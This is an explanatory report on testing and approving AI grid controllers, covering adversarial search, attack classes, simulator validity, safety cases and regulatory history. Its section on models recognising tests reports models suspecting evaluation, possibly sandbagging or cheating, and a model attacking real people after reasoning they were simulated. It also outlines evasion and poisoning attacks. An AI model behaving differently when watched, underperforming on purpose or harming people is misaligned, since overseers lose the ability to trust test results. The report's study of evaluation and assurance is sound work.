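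The controller could still meet its target despite this failure. If the four conditions were independent, the failure would occur in one disturbance in 160,000, well within the limit of one in 10,000. But they are unlikely to be independent, since high solar output usually goes with a faster fall in frequency. If all four always reached their worst 5% together, the controller would fail in one disturbance in 20. The search identifies a combination to investigate, and the evaluators need data from the grid to find out how common it is. How often it occurs naturally would not matter if an attacker could cause it.

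The worst outcome a search finds may not be the worst possible, while a proof sets a limit that no outcome can exceed. In the power-flow networks that Venzke and colleagues studied, a good search would probably have closed much of the gap between the worst random sample and the proved worst case, but without the proof nobody could have known how much of the gap remained. However, a search works on the whole simulated system, including parts that no verifier can handle.

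### When the search finds nothing

Evaluators could report that they "found no failures" after an afternoon's work or a year's. They should therefore state how many runs they made, which methods they used, and whether they could see inside the controller or only send it inputs. They should also show how the worst result changed during the search. If the lowest frequency was 48.4 hertz after 1,000 runs, 47.9 after 10,000 and 47.6 after 100,000, the controller has passed, but another 100,000 runs might well produce a failure. The result would be more reassuring if the lowest frequency had stayed at 48.4 hertz after the first 1,000 runs.

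Comparing the faults found by two independent teams can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the faults the first team found, so it may have found about half of all the faults there are, which suggests a total of 20. The teams found 16 between them, so both missed about four. This estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, but some are hard for everybody, so the true number is probably higher.

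Attackers have more ways in than a simulated disturbance. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft taxonomy written with four co-authors for NIST, sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its key terms include four broad classes of attack, which apply to infrastructure roughly as follows:

| Class | General meaning | Possible effect in a control room | What a tester can do |
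| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | Altered inputs cause a wrong output | False measurements hide a shortage from the controller | Search for the most harmful change within set limits |
| Data poisoning | Corrupted training data causes faulty learning | The controller neglects one region | Trace where the data came from and retrain without suspect parts |
| Privacy breach | The attacker extracts confidential information | An AI assistant reveals weak points in the grid | Check whether planted secrets leak |
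| Abuse | The attacker uses the system for a purpose its owner did not intend | An assistant helps an intruder understand the plant | Attempt forbidden tasks and record the results |

The result of an adversarial test depends heavily on how much the attacker is assumed to know. A controller that withstands a stranger who sees only its outputs may fail against a former employee of the vendor. Poisoning is particularly hard to test for, because a model can behave normally until one rare input triggers the fault. A search guided by small changes in the outcome may find nothing that leads it to that input.

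According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps and often use other software. This makes it more relevant to a control-room assistant with access to manuals and switching plans than to the controller. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

In June, NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, and used it to argue for continuously monitoring and updating AI security. That is sensible advice for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their possible inputs. Engineers can still prove that a particular small network withstands every input in a stated range, as they have with the aircraft networks.

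### From the simulator to the real grid

When testers search hard for conditions that make the simulated grid collapse, some of the collapses they find are caused by errors in the simulator. They should repeat the worst cases in a more detailed simulator or on real hardware before they blame the controller. Simulator errors that hide real failures are more dangerous, because nobody investigates a failure that does not appear in the simulation.

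One number can be enough to cause it. When a 50-hertz grid suddenly loses P megawatts of supply, its frequency initially falls at a rate of:

50 × P / (2 × E) hertz per second

Here E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. With E at 100,000, losing 2,000 megawatts makes the frequency fall at 0.5 hertz per second. If nothing else responded, the frequency would drop from 50 to 47.5 hertz in five seconds. On a sunny day with half as many machines spinning, it would take 2.5 seconds. A controller that needs three seconds to respond would fail on the real grid that day, even if it had passed in a simulator with E set to 100,000.

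Engineers can check E against field data, because power stations fail fairly often without endangering the grid. Suppose a station supplying 500 megawatts disconnects. The simulator predicts that frequency will initially fall by 0.125 hertz per second, but instruments record 0.15. E was therefore actually about 83,000 at that moment, and a loss of 2,000 megawatts would have made frequency fall by 0.6 hertz per second. The engineers correct the model and repeat the check after each failure. After a few dozen, they know how large the simulator's errors usually are, and the controller should pass by a margin larger than that.

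Engineers should set aside some events when they adjust a simulator, then test whether it can predict them. This is a better test than reproducing the 28 April blackout after months of adjustment, which shows only that engineers can make the simulator fit that event.

Even a good record of this kind comes mostly from small disturbances. In a collapse, generators disconnect to protect themselves, voltages leave their normal range and old relays act on settings that nobody has checked for years. The Iberian blackout provides data on one such collapse on one grid. For larger disturbances, engineers have to test the parts separately, for example by subjecting a real generator controller to extreme voltages in a laboratory, and then rely on the simulator to predict how the parts behave together. A regulator can accept this, but it should treat 30,000 simulated successes as evidence about the simulated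 grid and ask for a separate estimate of how much the real grid may differ.

### Models that recognise a test

The load-disconnecting controller can't detect that its grid is simulated, but a general-purpose model inside an operator's assistant might. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell a test from real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, mostly chats and coding sessions. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between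 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. A poor choice of questions could lower the scores by up to 0.08. Because the models were asked whether each record came from a test, the scores don't show whether they would consider this unprompted.

Models often consider, without being prompted, that they might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model will misbehave given the chance, rather than what it is able to do. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people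 oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites an Anthropic measure that comes closer to behaviour. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator can't tell whether to adjust the test result up or down.

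Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it expects no real consequences. In an ability test, it may underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly weaken the evidence from a pre-deployment test. Suppose a control-room assistant gives safe advice in 300 simulated emergencies. By the usual calculation, this supports a failure rate below 1%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only 12 runs show how it advises when it suspects nothing, and 12 clean runs support a limit of only about 22%. This reading is pessimistic because the model may well behave the same way in both cases, but someone has to show that it does. The 96% figure comes from alignment evaluations, and control-room tests might arouse more or less suspicion.

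Reading a model's answers won't establish whether it recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six smaller models with openly available weights. A simple measure of each model's internal state distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 at the best point in the network. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal measure barely predicted which answers did contain one. The measure may partly reflect the style of test questions rather than anything like a belief. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

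Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a UK AI Security Institute test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. The equivalent in a control room would be an assistant that treats a real emergency as an exercise.

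### Fixed controllers and what evaluators do

A fixed, narrow controller largely avoids this problem. It receives a few hundred numbers, performs the same arithmetic every time and has learned nothing about evaluators. It can still respond differently in simulation if the simulated measurements are cleaner than real ones, but this is ordinary distribution shift, which testers can reduce by adding realistic noise. They can also record the controller's inputs and outputs in service, run the inputs through the approved version in a laboratory and check that the outputs match exactly. The remaining danger is that someone could program the controller to recognise the test, as happened with car emissions tests.

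Evaluators can partly address the problem of general-purpose models recognising tests. They can build tests from records of real work, measure how often the model identifies a task as a possible test, and report its behaviour separately for those cases. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also alter the internal state associated with being tested. In three of the four models Heidari and colleagues studied, pushing this state towards "test" increased mentions of testing. Pushing it the other way did not reliably reduce these mentions, which were already rare. Li and colleagues cite other studies in which such changes altered safety-relevant behaviour.

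Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. This is the right default for infrastructure, where nobody can guarantee that a model will recognise that a real emergency is real. But this rule covers only bad behaviour. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for such misbehaviour as nascent, so good behaviour in them deserves less weight than a good score on a test of ability.

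The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before deployment is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It favours staged deployment, live monitoring and permission that must be renewed. A utility could begin by giving a second copy of the assistant the same live alarms as the operators, without showing them its advice. The model would have little reason to suspect a test, because its inputs would be real. But nearly all those inputs would come from ordinary days, and a model might mistake a staged emergency for a test. Until evaluators can measure how the assistant behaves in a real emergency, the utility can limit what it can do, for instance by giving it no access to switches and having an engineer check any switching advice against an independent calculation.

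## Safety cases: joining the evidence into an argument

A grid operator that wants to switch on the load-disconnecting controller may by now have 30,000 simulated runs without a failure, a proof about the backup device, a few hundred tests on real breakers and a year of records from uneventful days. Each item is evidence on a different question, and a regulator still has to decide whether together they are sufficient. A safety case sets out the reasoning from this evidence to the conclusion that the controller is acceptably safe for this use on this grid.

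### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Leaking gas exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that operators should do more than follow detailed rules. Each should identify the major hazards of its platform and show a regulator that it had them under control. Under regulations made in 1992, operators could no longer run a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case. British nuclear sites and large chemical works already produced similar documents.

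An inspector with a checklist checks only what is on the list. That works for fire doors, but nobody yet has a good checklist for an AI controller. A safety case instead requires the operator to argue from evidence that the system is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in that argument.

### The parts of a safety case

A claim about the controller's circuit breakers is small enough to show all the parts:

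- **Claim:** the 40 breakers that the backup device uses open within 0.3 seconds.
- **Context:** these 40 breakers, serviced once a year, in any weather the region normally gets.
- **Evidence:** technicians timed each breaker three times last April, and the slowest of the 120 openings took 0.24 seconds.
- **Argument:** breakers of this type slow by at most 0.02 seconds between services, so all 40 should stay within the limit.
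- **Remaining doubt:** nobody timed them in winter, when cold can stiffen the grease.

Without the argument, a regulator would have 120 timing records but no reason to think that a breaker that was fast in April will be fast in January. Writing the argument down also exposes that doubt, which is easy to settle once someone notices it.

A full safety case breaks one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

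### A safety case for the controller

The operator starts by listing hazards. The controller could fail to stop a collapse, black out districts needlessly, or disconnect a district that is supplying power. It could worsen excess voltage by disconnecting load. An attacker could feed it false measurements, and staff could be slow to restore supply after a mistake.

The operating domain comes next. Suppose the operator seeks approval for sudden losses of up to 3,000 megawatts when the grid's spinning machines store at least 75,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. Frequency then initially falls by no more than 1 hertz per second, the limit that the proof about the backup assumes. The domain also requires voltage to be within its normal range.

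The safety case also has to cover what happens outside the domain, because a grid operator can't limit disturbances to 3,000 megawatts the way a pilot can avoid weather that the aircraft's approval doesn't cover. Above that limit, the controller hands over to conventional relays, and that handover needs its own tests.

The main claim is that the controller, with its backup, fails at most once in 10,000 demands on this grid and rarely disconnects anybody needlessly. It rests on these smaller claims:

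| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hazard list leaves out nothing important | Workshops with control-room staff and protection engineers; a review of past blackouts | The next blackout may be of a new type |
| On the simulated grid, the AI fails at most once in 10,000 demands | 30,000 random runs without a failure; an adversarial search that found none | The random runs may include too few sunny days |
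| If the AI fails, the backup keeps the frequency above 47.5 hertz | A machine-checked proof; breaker timings; hourly metering of the load reserved for the backup | Measured limits go out of date |
| Needless disconnections are rare | One year in which the AI made decisions without carrying them out, with no false alarm | One year supports a limit of only about three a year |
| The installed equipment works as designed | Plant trials in which each command opened the right breaker during planned maintenance | The trials took place on a calm grid |
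| Staff notice a wrong disconnection and restore supply within 30 minutes | Training records and drills for every shift | Staff knew it was a drill |
| In a real collapse, the grid behaves as the simulator predicts | None | All of it |

Without the last claim, the 30,000 runs are evidence only about a computer program. A regulator reading a folder of test reports could easily miss that the claim is absent, because every report describes a success.

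Some arithmetic shows how much such a gap matters. Suppose the regulator is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and that a sound argument means one failure in 100,000 demands. If the argument is unsound, the controller fails once in ten. The overall probability of failure is then:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

That is one failure in 1,000 demands, ten times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Another 30,000 runs on the same simulator would barely change the result. The operator would do better to spend the money on evidence for its weakest claim.

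Conditions of approval can deal with some of the other doubts:

- The operator uses only the software version that the evaluators tested.
- It returns control to the conventional relays whenever stored energy drops below 75,000 megawatt-seconds.
- Technicians time the breakers every year, once in winter.
- After each power station failure, engineers compare the simulator's prediction with the measurements and report large errors.
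- The approval ends after three years or after the first real demand, unless the regulator renews it.

None of these supplies the missing evidence before launch. The operator could instead make a weaker main claim, that the grid will be at least as safe with the controller as with relays alone. This claim depends mostly on the backup, which requires a few measured limits to hold in a collapse, whereas the original claim depends on the simulator being right about thousands of machines at once. A regulator could reasonably approve the controller on the weaker claim and refuse to endorse the figure of one in 10,000.

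### What nuclear regulators expect

Nuclear regulators have reached a similar position. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sets out principles but imposes no requirements. The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. They are most cautious about uses where failure would be serious and nobody has time to check the output, such as optimising control and protection. In those cases, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to deal with its failures.

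The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) say that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. The claim about failure probability is too broad for a small, fixed controller in a simulator, but fair for one in a real plant.

They advise basing the safety argument on the design around the AI. Conventional equipment should limit what the AI can output, several independent layers should protect the plant, and operators should practise taking control from the AI and giving it back. Developers should also compare the system with existing standards, identify what the standards don't cover, and find other ways to control those risks.

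The paper also gives an example of an indirect hazard. An AI tool that has no direct role in any safety function recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbines. The turbines then trip more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor and put extra demand on its protection system. Similarly, if a forecasting tool leads grid staff to hold fewer reserves, the load-disconnecting controller may face a demand every month instead of less than once a year.

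The American follow-up has been modest. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some needed clarification. It is now working with French and German organisations on language software that helps regulators analyse documents such as incident reports. That may make regulators more efficient, but it won't help applicants work out how to justify using AI in a reactor.

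Britain has tried out safety arguments for AI in the nuclear sector. A 2023 pilot recommended a hazard analysis for each use of an AI system, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. It also advised developers to assume that their training data is no longer adequate when a system moves to a new job. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a second round, in which the British regulator and four nuclear companies wrote mock safety arguments for planned uses of AI. Each argument had three main claims: that the requirements are defined well enough, that the system meets them at first, and that it will continue to meet them.

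In one of the planned uses, AI inspects X-ray images of welds. It must be shown, with 95% confidence, to find at least 90% of serious defects, which would take a test on 29 defective welds with none missed. A radiographer reviews every image in which the AI finds a serious defect but only a sample of those it clears. Any defect the AI misses will be among the cleared images, so safety depends heavily on the size of that sample. The developers trained and tested the AI only on images with defects, so their tests can't show how often it would reject a sound weld.

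Another use is sorting radioactive waste. People now do this without putting anything in the wrong category, while the AI detects about 80% of the items it should. A separate gamma detector checks the items the AI picks out. As described, this check catches wrong picks but not the items the AI misses, so the safety case must include another way to catch those.

ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with British rules, though it had limited information and this is not a formal position. It expects operators to show that they have reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and to compare the AI with the alternatives. Where an AI component's reliability is uncertain, operators should start with strict controls and relax them as they gain experience. They also have to decide in advance which changes to the system or its data would require new tests.

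In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British regulator, the consultancy Adelard says it thinks it is currently infeasible for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. A safety case should therefore show that the plant can tolerate the AI's failures or detect and recover from them, and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Adelard doubts that anybody could justify using AI that keeps learning in service. It also warns against adding a human supervisor mainly to have somebody to blame, since supervision works only if the person can recognise a failure and act in time.

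These principles suit the controller because its backup exists to tolerate the AI's failures. They are less helpful to an applicant who wants to know how much evidence is enough. Adelard lists a set of assurance principles for AI among the research the nuclear industry still needs.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators specify in more detail what they expect of the developer. Traditionally, engineers writing aircraft software start from written requirements and show that the code meets each one. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that this method is unsuitable for neural networks because they get their behaviour from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a replacement called learning assurance, in which the developer has to justify the data and the training process as well as the finished model.

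The developer first describes how people will use the system, the conditions in which the whole system will operate, and the conditions its machine-learning part must handle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers have had no further guidance on defining these, and proposes a standard table for them. For the controller, the table would list the permitted ranges of frequency, voltage, stored energy and measurement delay.

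The developer must then show that the data represent those conditions and that the model performs well on cases it hasn't seen. EASA (2026) also expects evidence on abnormal and extreme cases, a link from the test results to the aircraft's safety assessment, and a realistic account of what the crew would do when the AI fails. The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the AI. A tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. By that standard, an AI that chooses the test cases for the controller would need approval, but one that writes proofs might not, because a separate program checks them.

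In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this work. EASA says they respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to each branch of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, describes the main restrictions. Applicants would have to complete a risk assessment before seeking authorisation. EASA would at first limit how critical an AI system's task may be. It would also ban learning in service, so developers would have to retrain models offline and document each update.

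The controller would belong to EASA's highest level of autonomy, where people may have no chance to intervene. In June, EASA (2026) published draft technical guidance that covers both that level and reinforcement learning. Approvals may be far off. The head of training at a flight school told Halldale that EASA expects to wait until 2050 to approve the first systems whose decisions people can't override. Power companies are unlikely to wait that long and have less reason to, because a simple backup can take over from a grid controller more easily than from a pilot.

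### AMLAS and the functional-safety standards

Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, in 2021. It is a method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. The British nuclear regulator used it as an example of good practice from another industry. It has six stages, and each produces evidence and a piece of the argument:

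| Stage | What the developer does | For the controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Takes the model's safety task from the system's hazard analysis | Choose districts that stop the fall in frequency |
| Requirements | Turns the task into measurable performance and robustness | Correct choice within half a second, even with one sensor missing |
| Data | Shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Enough sunny days, and correct records of solar panels |
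| Learning | Records and justifies the choice of model and training | Explain why a small network is enough |
| Verification | Tests the model on data kept from its developers | 30,000 disturbances from an independent team |
| Deployment | Tests the model in the full system and plans its monitoring | Real breakers, late measurements, handover to the backup |

AMLAS sets no pass mark. The developer has to propose and defend one, and the regulator has to judge the defence. AMLAS also starts from the hazard analysis, so a developer who follows the method perfectly can still miss a hazard, such as excess voltage, that the analysis left out.

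Functional-safety engineers have a parallel effort. Their main standard, IEC 61508, predates modern AI, so the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to Class I, Class II requires additional measures, and no known measures are sufficient for Class III. The report also distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI used only during development. The controller's small network would probably fall into Class II, while a large language model in the same role would be hard to place anywhere but Class III.

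TR 5469 contains only guidance, so a vendor can't fail to comply with it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, with three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. An assessor could check the requirements, and a grid operator could write them into a contract. Neither document has legal force unless a law or contract refers to it.

### A certificate for the management system

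A vendor may offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence. The standard covers an organisation's system for managing AI, including its leadership, risk management, performance reviews and improvement, so an auditor can award the certificate without seeing the controller operate.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) tried to measure the difference in *CEDAR-42001*. They broke the standard into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. They scored the company on whether it met each requirement and on how mature its practice was relative to the danger involved. The company met 89.9% of the requirements assessed, but only 34.3% of those reached the category for high assurance. Other reasonable definitions of that category gave figures between 22.4% and 46.2%. Because the company is invented, these results show that the two measures can differ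 widely, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in real companies.

They also applied the method to an accident in October 2023, when another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over to the roadside as programmed, with the pedestrian still underneath. A management audit could well have found the weaknesses in incident reporting that investigators later identified, but discovering that the car could lose track of a person beneath it required testing the car.

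The certificate can support a claim in the controller's safety case that the vendor will record faults, control software versions and tell customers about problems. It doesn't support any of the claims about frequency.

### Nimrod and the case for "safe anyway"

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, and it should have identified this danger.

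*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official investigation led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Many hazards were still open or unclassified when BAE Systems presented its work as finished. QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, failed to challenge the work properly.

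The same could easily happen to the controller. By the time somebody writes the safety case, the operator has paid for the system and announced a launch date. An author whose task is to show that the controller is safe will look for evidence that it is, and the engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this bias. Language models could make the problem worse, because a fluent document is no longer evidence that anybody thought hard about the plant. Adelard lists writing safety cases among the possible uses of generative AI in the nuclear industry.

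Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the aircraft. He was right about length, because a regulator who has to read thousands of pages will mostly just check that the documents were submitted.

Another remedy is to look deliberately for counter-evidence. In eliminative argumentation, a method from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers list the reasons each claim could be false and try to rule them out. For the claim about breakers, the list might include cold weather, a worn spring, a low battery and a timing device that reads short. Any reason the engineers can't rule out stays in the document as an open doubt. The method still depends on who writes the list, so the regulator should have an independent team write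 a second one, and pay that team for its time whatever it finds.

Direct evidence that safety cases improve decisions is scarce. In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources, interviewed about a dozen practitioners and collected the arguments for and against seven claimed benefits. Their report is a useful record of professional opinion, but it can't show whether regulators approve fewer dangerous systems when they have a safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2017) studied methods for calculating confidence in safety-case arguments and found that they could give implausible results. The calculation above deserves the same suspicion because its 1% doubt is a guess, though it does show where the risk lies.

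Accident statistics don't settle the question either, because Britain changed its offshore regulator and many of its rules after Piper Alpha, so a fall in accidents could have several causes. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could plant a serious flaw in the evidence for a controller, then give half of a group of experienced assessors a safety case and the other half the same evidence without the argument. They would then count how many in each half find the flaw.

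## What existing approval regimes have caught and missed

The best available evidence about compulsory approval comes from fields that already have it, and it overrepresents failures. When an approved aircraft crashes, investigators publish hundreds of pages on how it came to be approved, but usually nobody else hears about it when an examiner sends back a dangerous design and the manufacturer fixes it. Famous failures can therefore show how approval goes wrong, but not how often, or whether people would have been safer without it.

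The harm that approval prevents is visible mainly when countries decide differently about the same product. Companies sold thalidomide, a sedative, in dozens of countries from 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. American law already required drug makers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better data, and the company that had applied to sell thalidomide never got permission. Britain, which had no compulsory approval of medicines, had hundreds of cases, while the United States had 17 known cases, many from samples the company had given to doctors.

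The early doubts of Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for thalidomide, were about nerve damage, not birth defects. The approval process protected Americans largely by delaying the drug until doctors abroad discovered the harm. Holding back a load-disconnecting controller for a year would gain a regulator less, because controllers in other countries might not have to disconnect load even once in that time.

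### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia five months later, killing all 346 people on board. The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It took its input from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

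The MAX was the twelfth variation on a 1967 design, and the FAA amended the existing certificate instead of treating the MAX as a new aircraft. Boeing employees did much of the checking, under a scheme that lets company staff approve designs on the FAA's behalf. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail about four times as far as first planned.

The US transport department's inspector general investigated how the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX and found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, according to the aviation news site AVweb. But the FAA had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, partly because FAA guidance did not properly cover new technology in existing models. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) adds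 that the FAA was short of engineers and still did not thoroughly oversee the Boeing employees who approved designs.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, also blames Boeing for a lack of transparency. Republican members called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's central point, that Boeing lacked transparency, became harder for them to dispute in January 2021, when Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

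The two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months show that the rules had a serious gap. The Democratic staff concluded from them that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed, but two crashes can't show that the whole system was failing, and the Inspector General describes the FAA's safety record as historically excellent.

The FAA could not decide well which checks to delegate while it misunderstood what MCAS could do. An energy regulator could let the vendor of a grid controller test the display and logging, while the regulator tests any function that can disconnect customers. The vendor would also need to tell the regulator immediately if it raised the amount of load the controller may disconnect, for example from 500 to 2,000 megawatts.

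### Diesel cars that recognised the emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests, in which a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds. The cars' software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. It then switched on the full emissions controls, which it reduced on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They were not looking for cheating. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit. California's air regulator then ran its own tests, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide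 had the software.

The laboratory test measured emissions accurately, but the manufacturer knew exactly what the test would contain. The EU responded by adding road tests, in which traffic, weather and route vary. A regulator can't arrange a real grid collapse to test the controller, but it can keep some simulated disturbances secret and change them for every assessment. General-purpose models need more elaborate precautions because they may recognise a test without being programmed to.

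### PIP implants and the notified body

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved documents. At least 300,000 women received PIP implants. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 without discovering this. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French government inspectors found it in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

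A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or read the manufacturer's business records. It did have to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. Purchase records could have revealed that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it made.

TÜV Rheinland had assessed a product that existed mainly on paper. The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. This kind of check is much easier for software, because an assessor can calculate a digital fingerprint of the version it tested, arrive at the control room unannounced and compare it with the fingerprint of the version that is running. Infrastructure providers in the EU assess themselves, so notified bodies don't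 make even announced visits to them.

### The Cruise permit

In the San Francisco accident of 2 October 2023, the Cruise robotaxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had remote staff who could assist its cars, but Surve and colleagues note that the staff could not intervene before the car finished pulling over.

Less than two months before the accident, California had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video of the first stop but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, and lawyers it hired reported that its staff had tried to play the full video over a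 poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The DMV could withdraw permission within weeks, which is fast for a regulator, but it depended on the permit holder to describe the accident. A regulator for the grid controller should receive the controller's log automatically and directly, so that the operator can explain the log but can't choose which parts the regulator sees.

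### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI medical devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall records. Nearly all had been cleared through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to try it on new patients.

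By November 2024, manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. Some were recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recalls, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. Of all the recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices, though only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

Manufacturers were more likely to recall devices without reported clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or on existing patient data (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if manufacturers recalled 4% of validated devices, they would recall about 10% of similar devices without reported validation.

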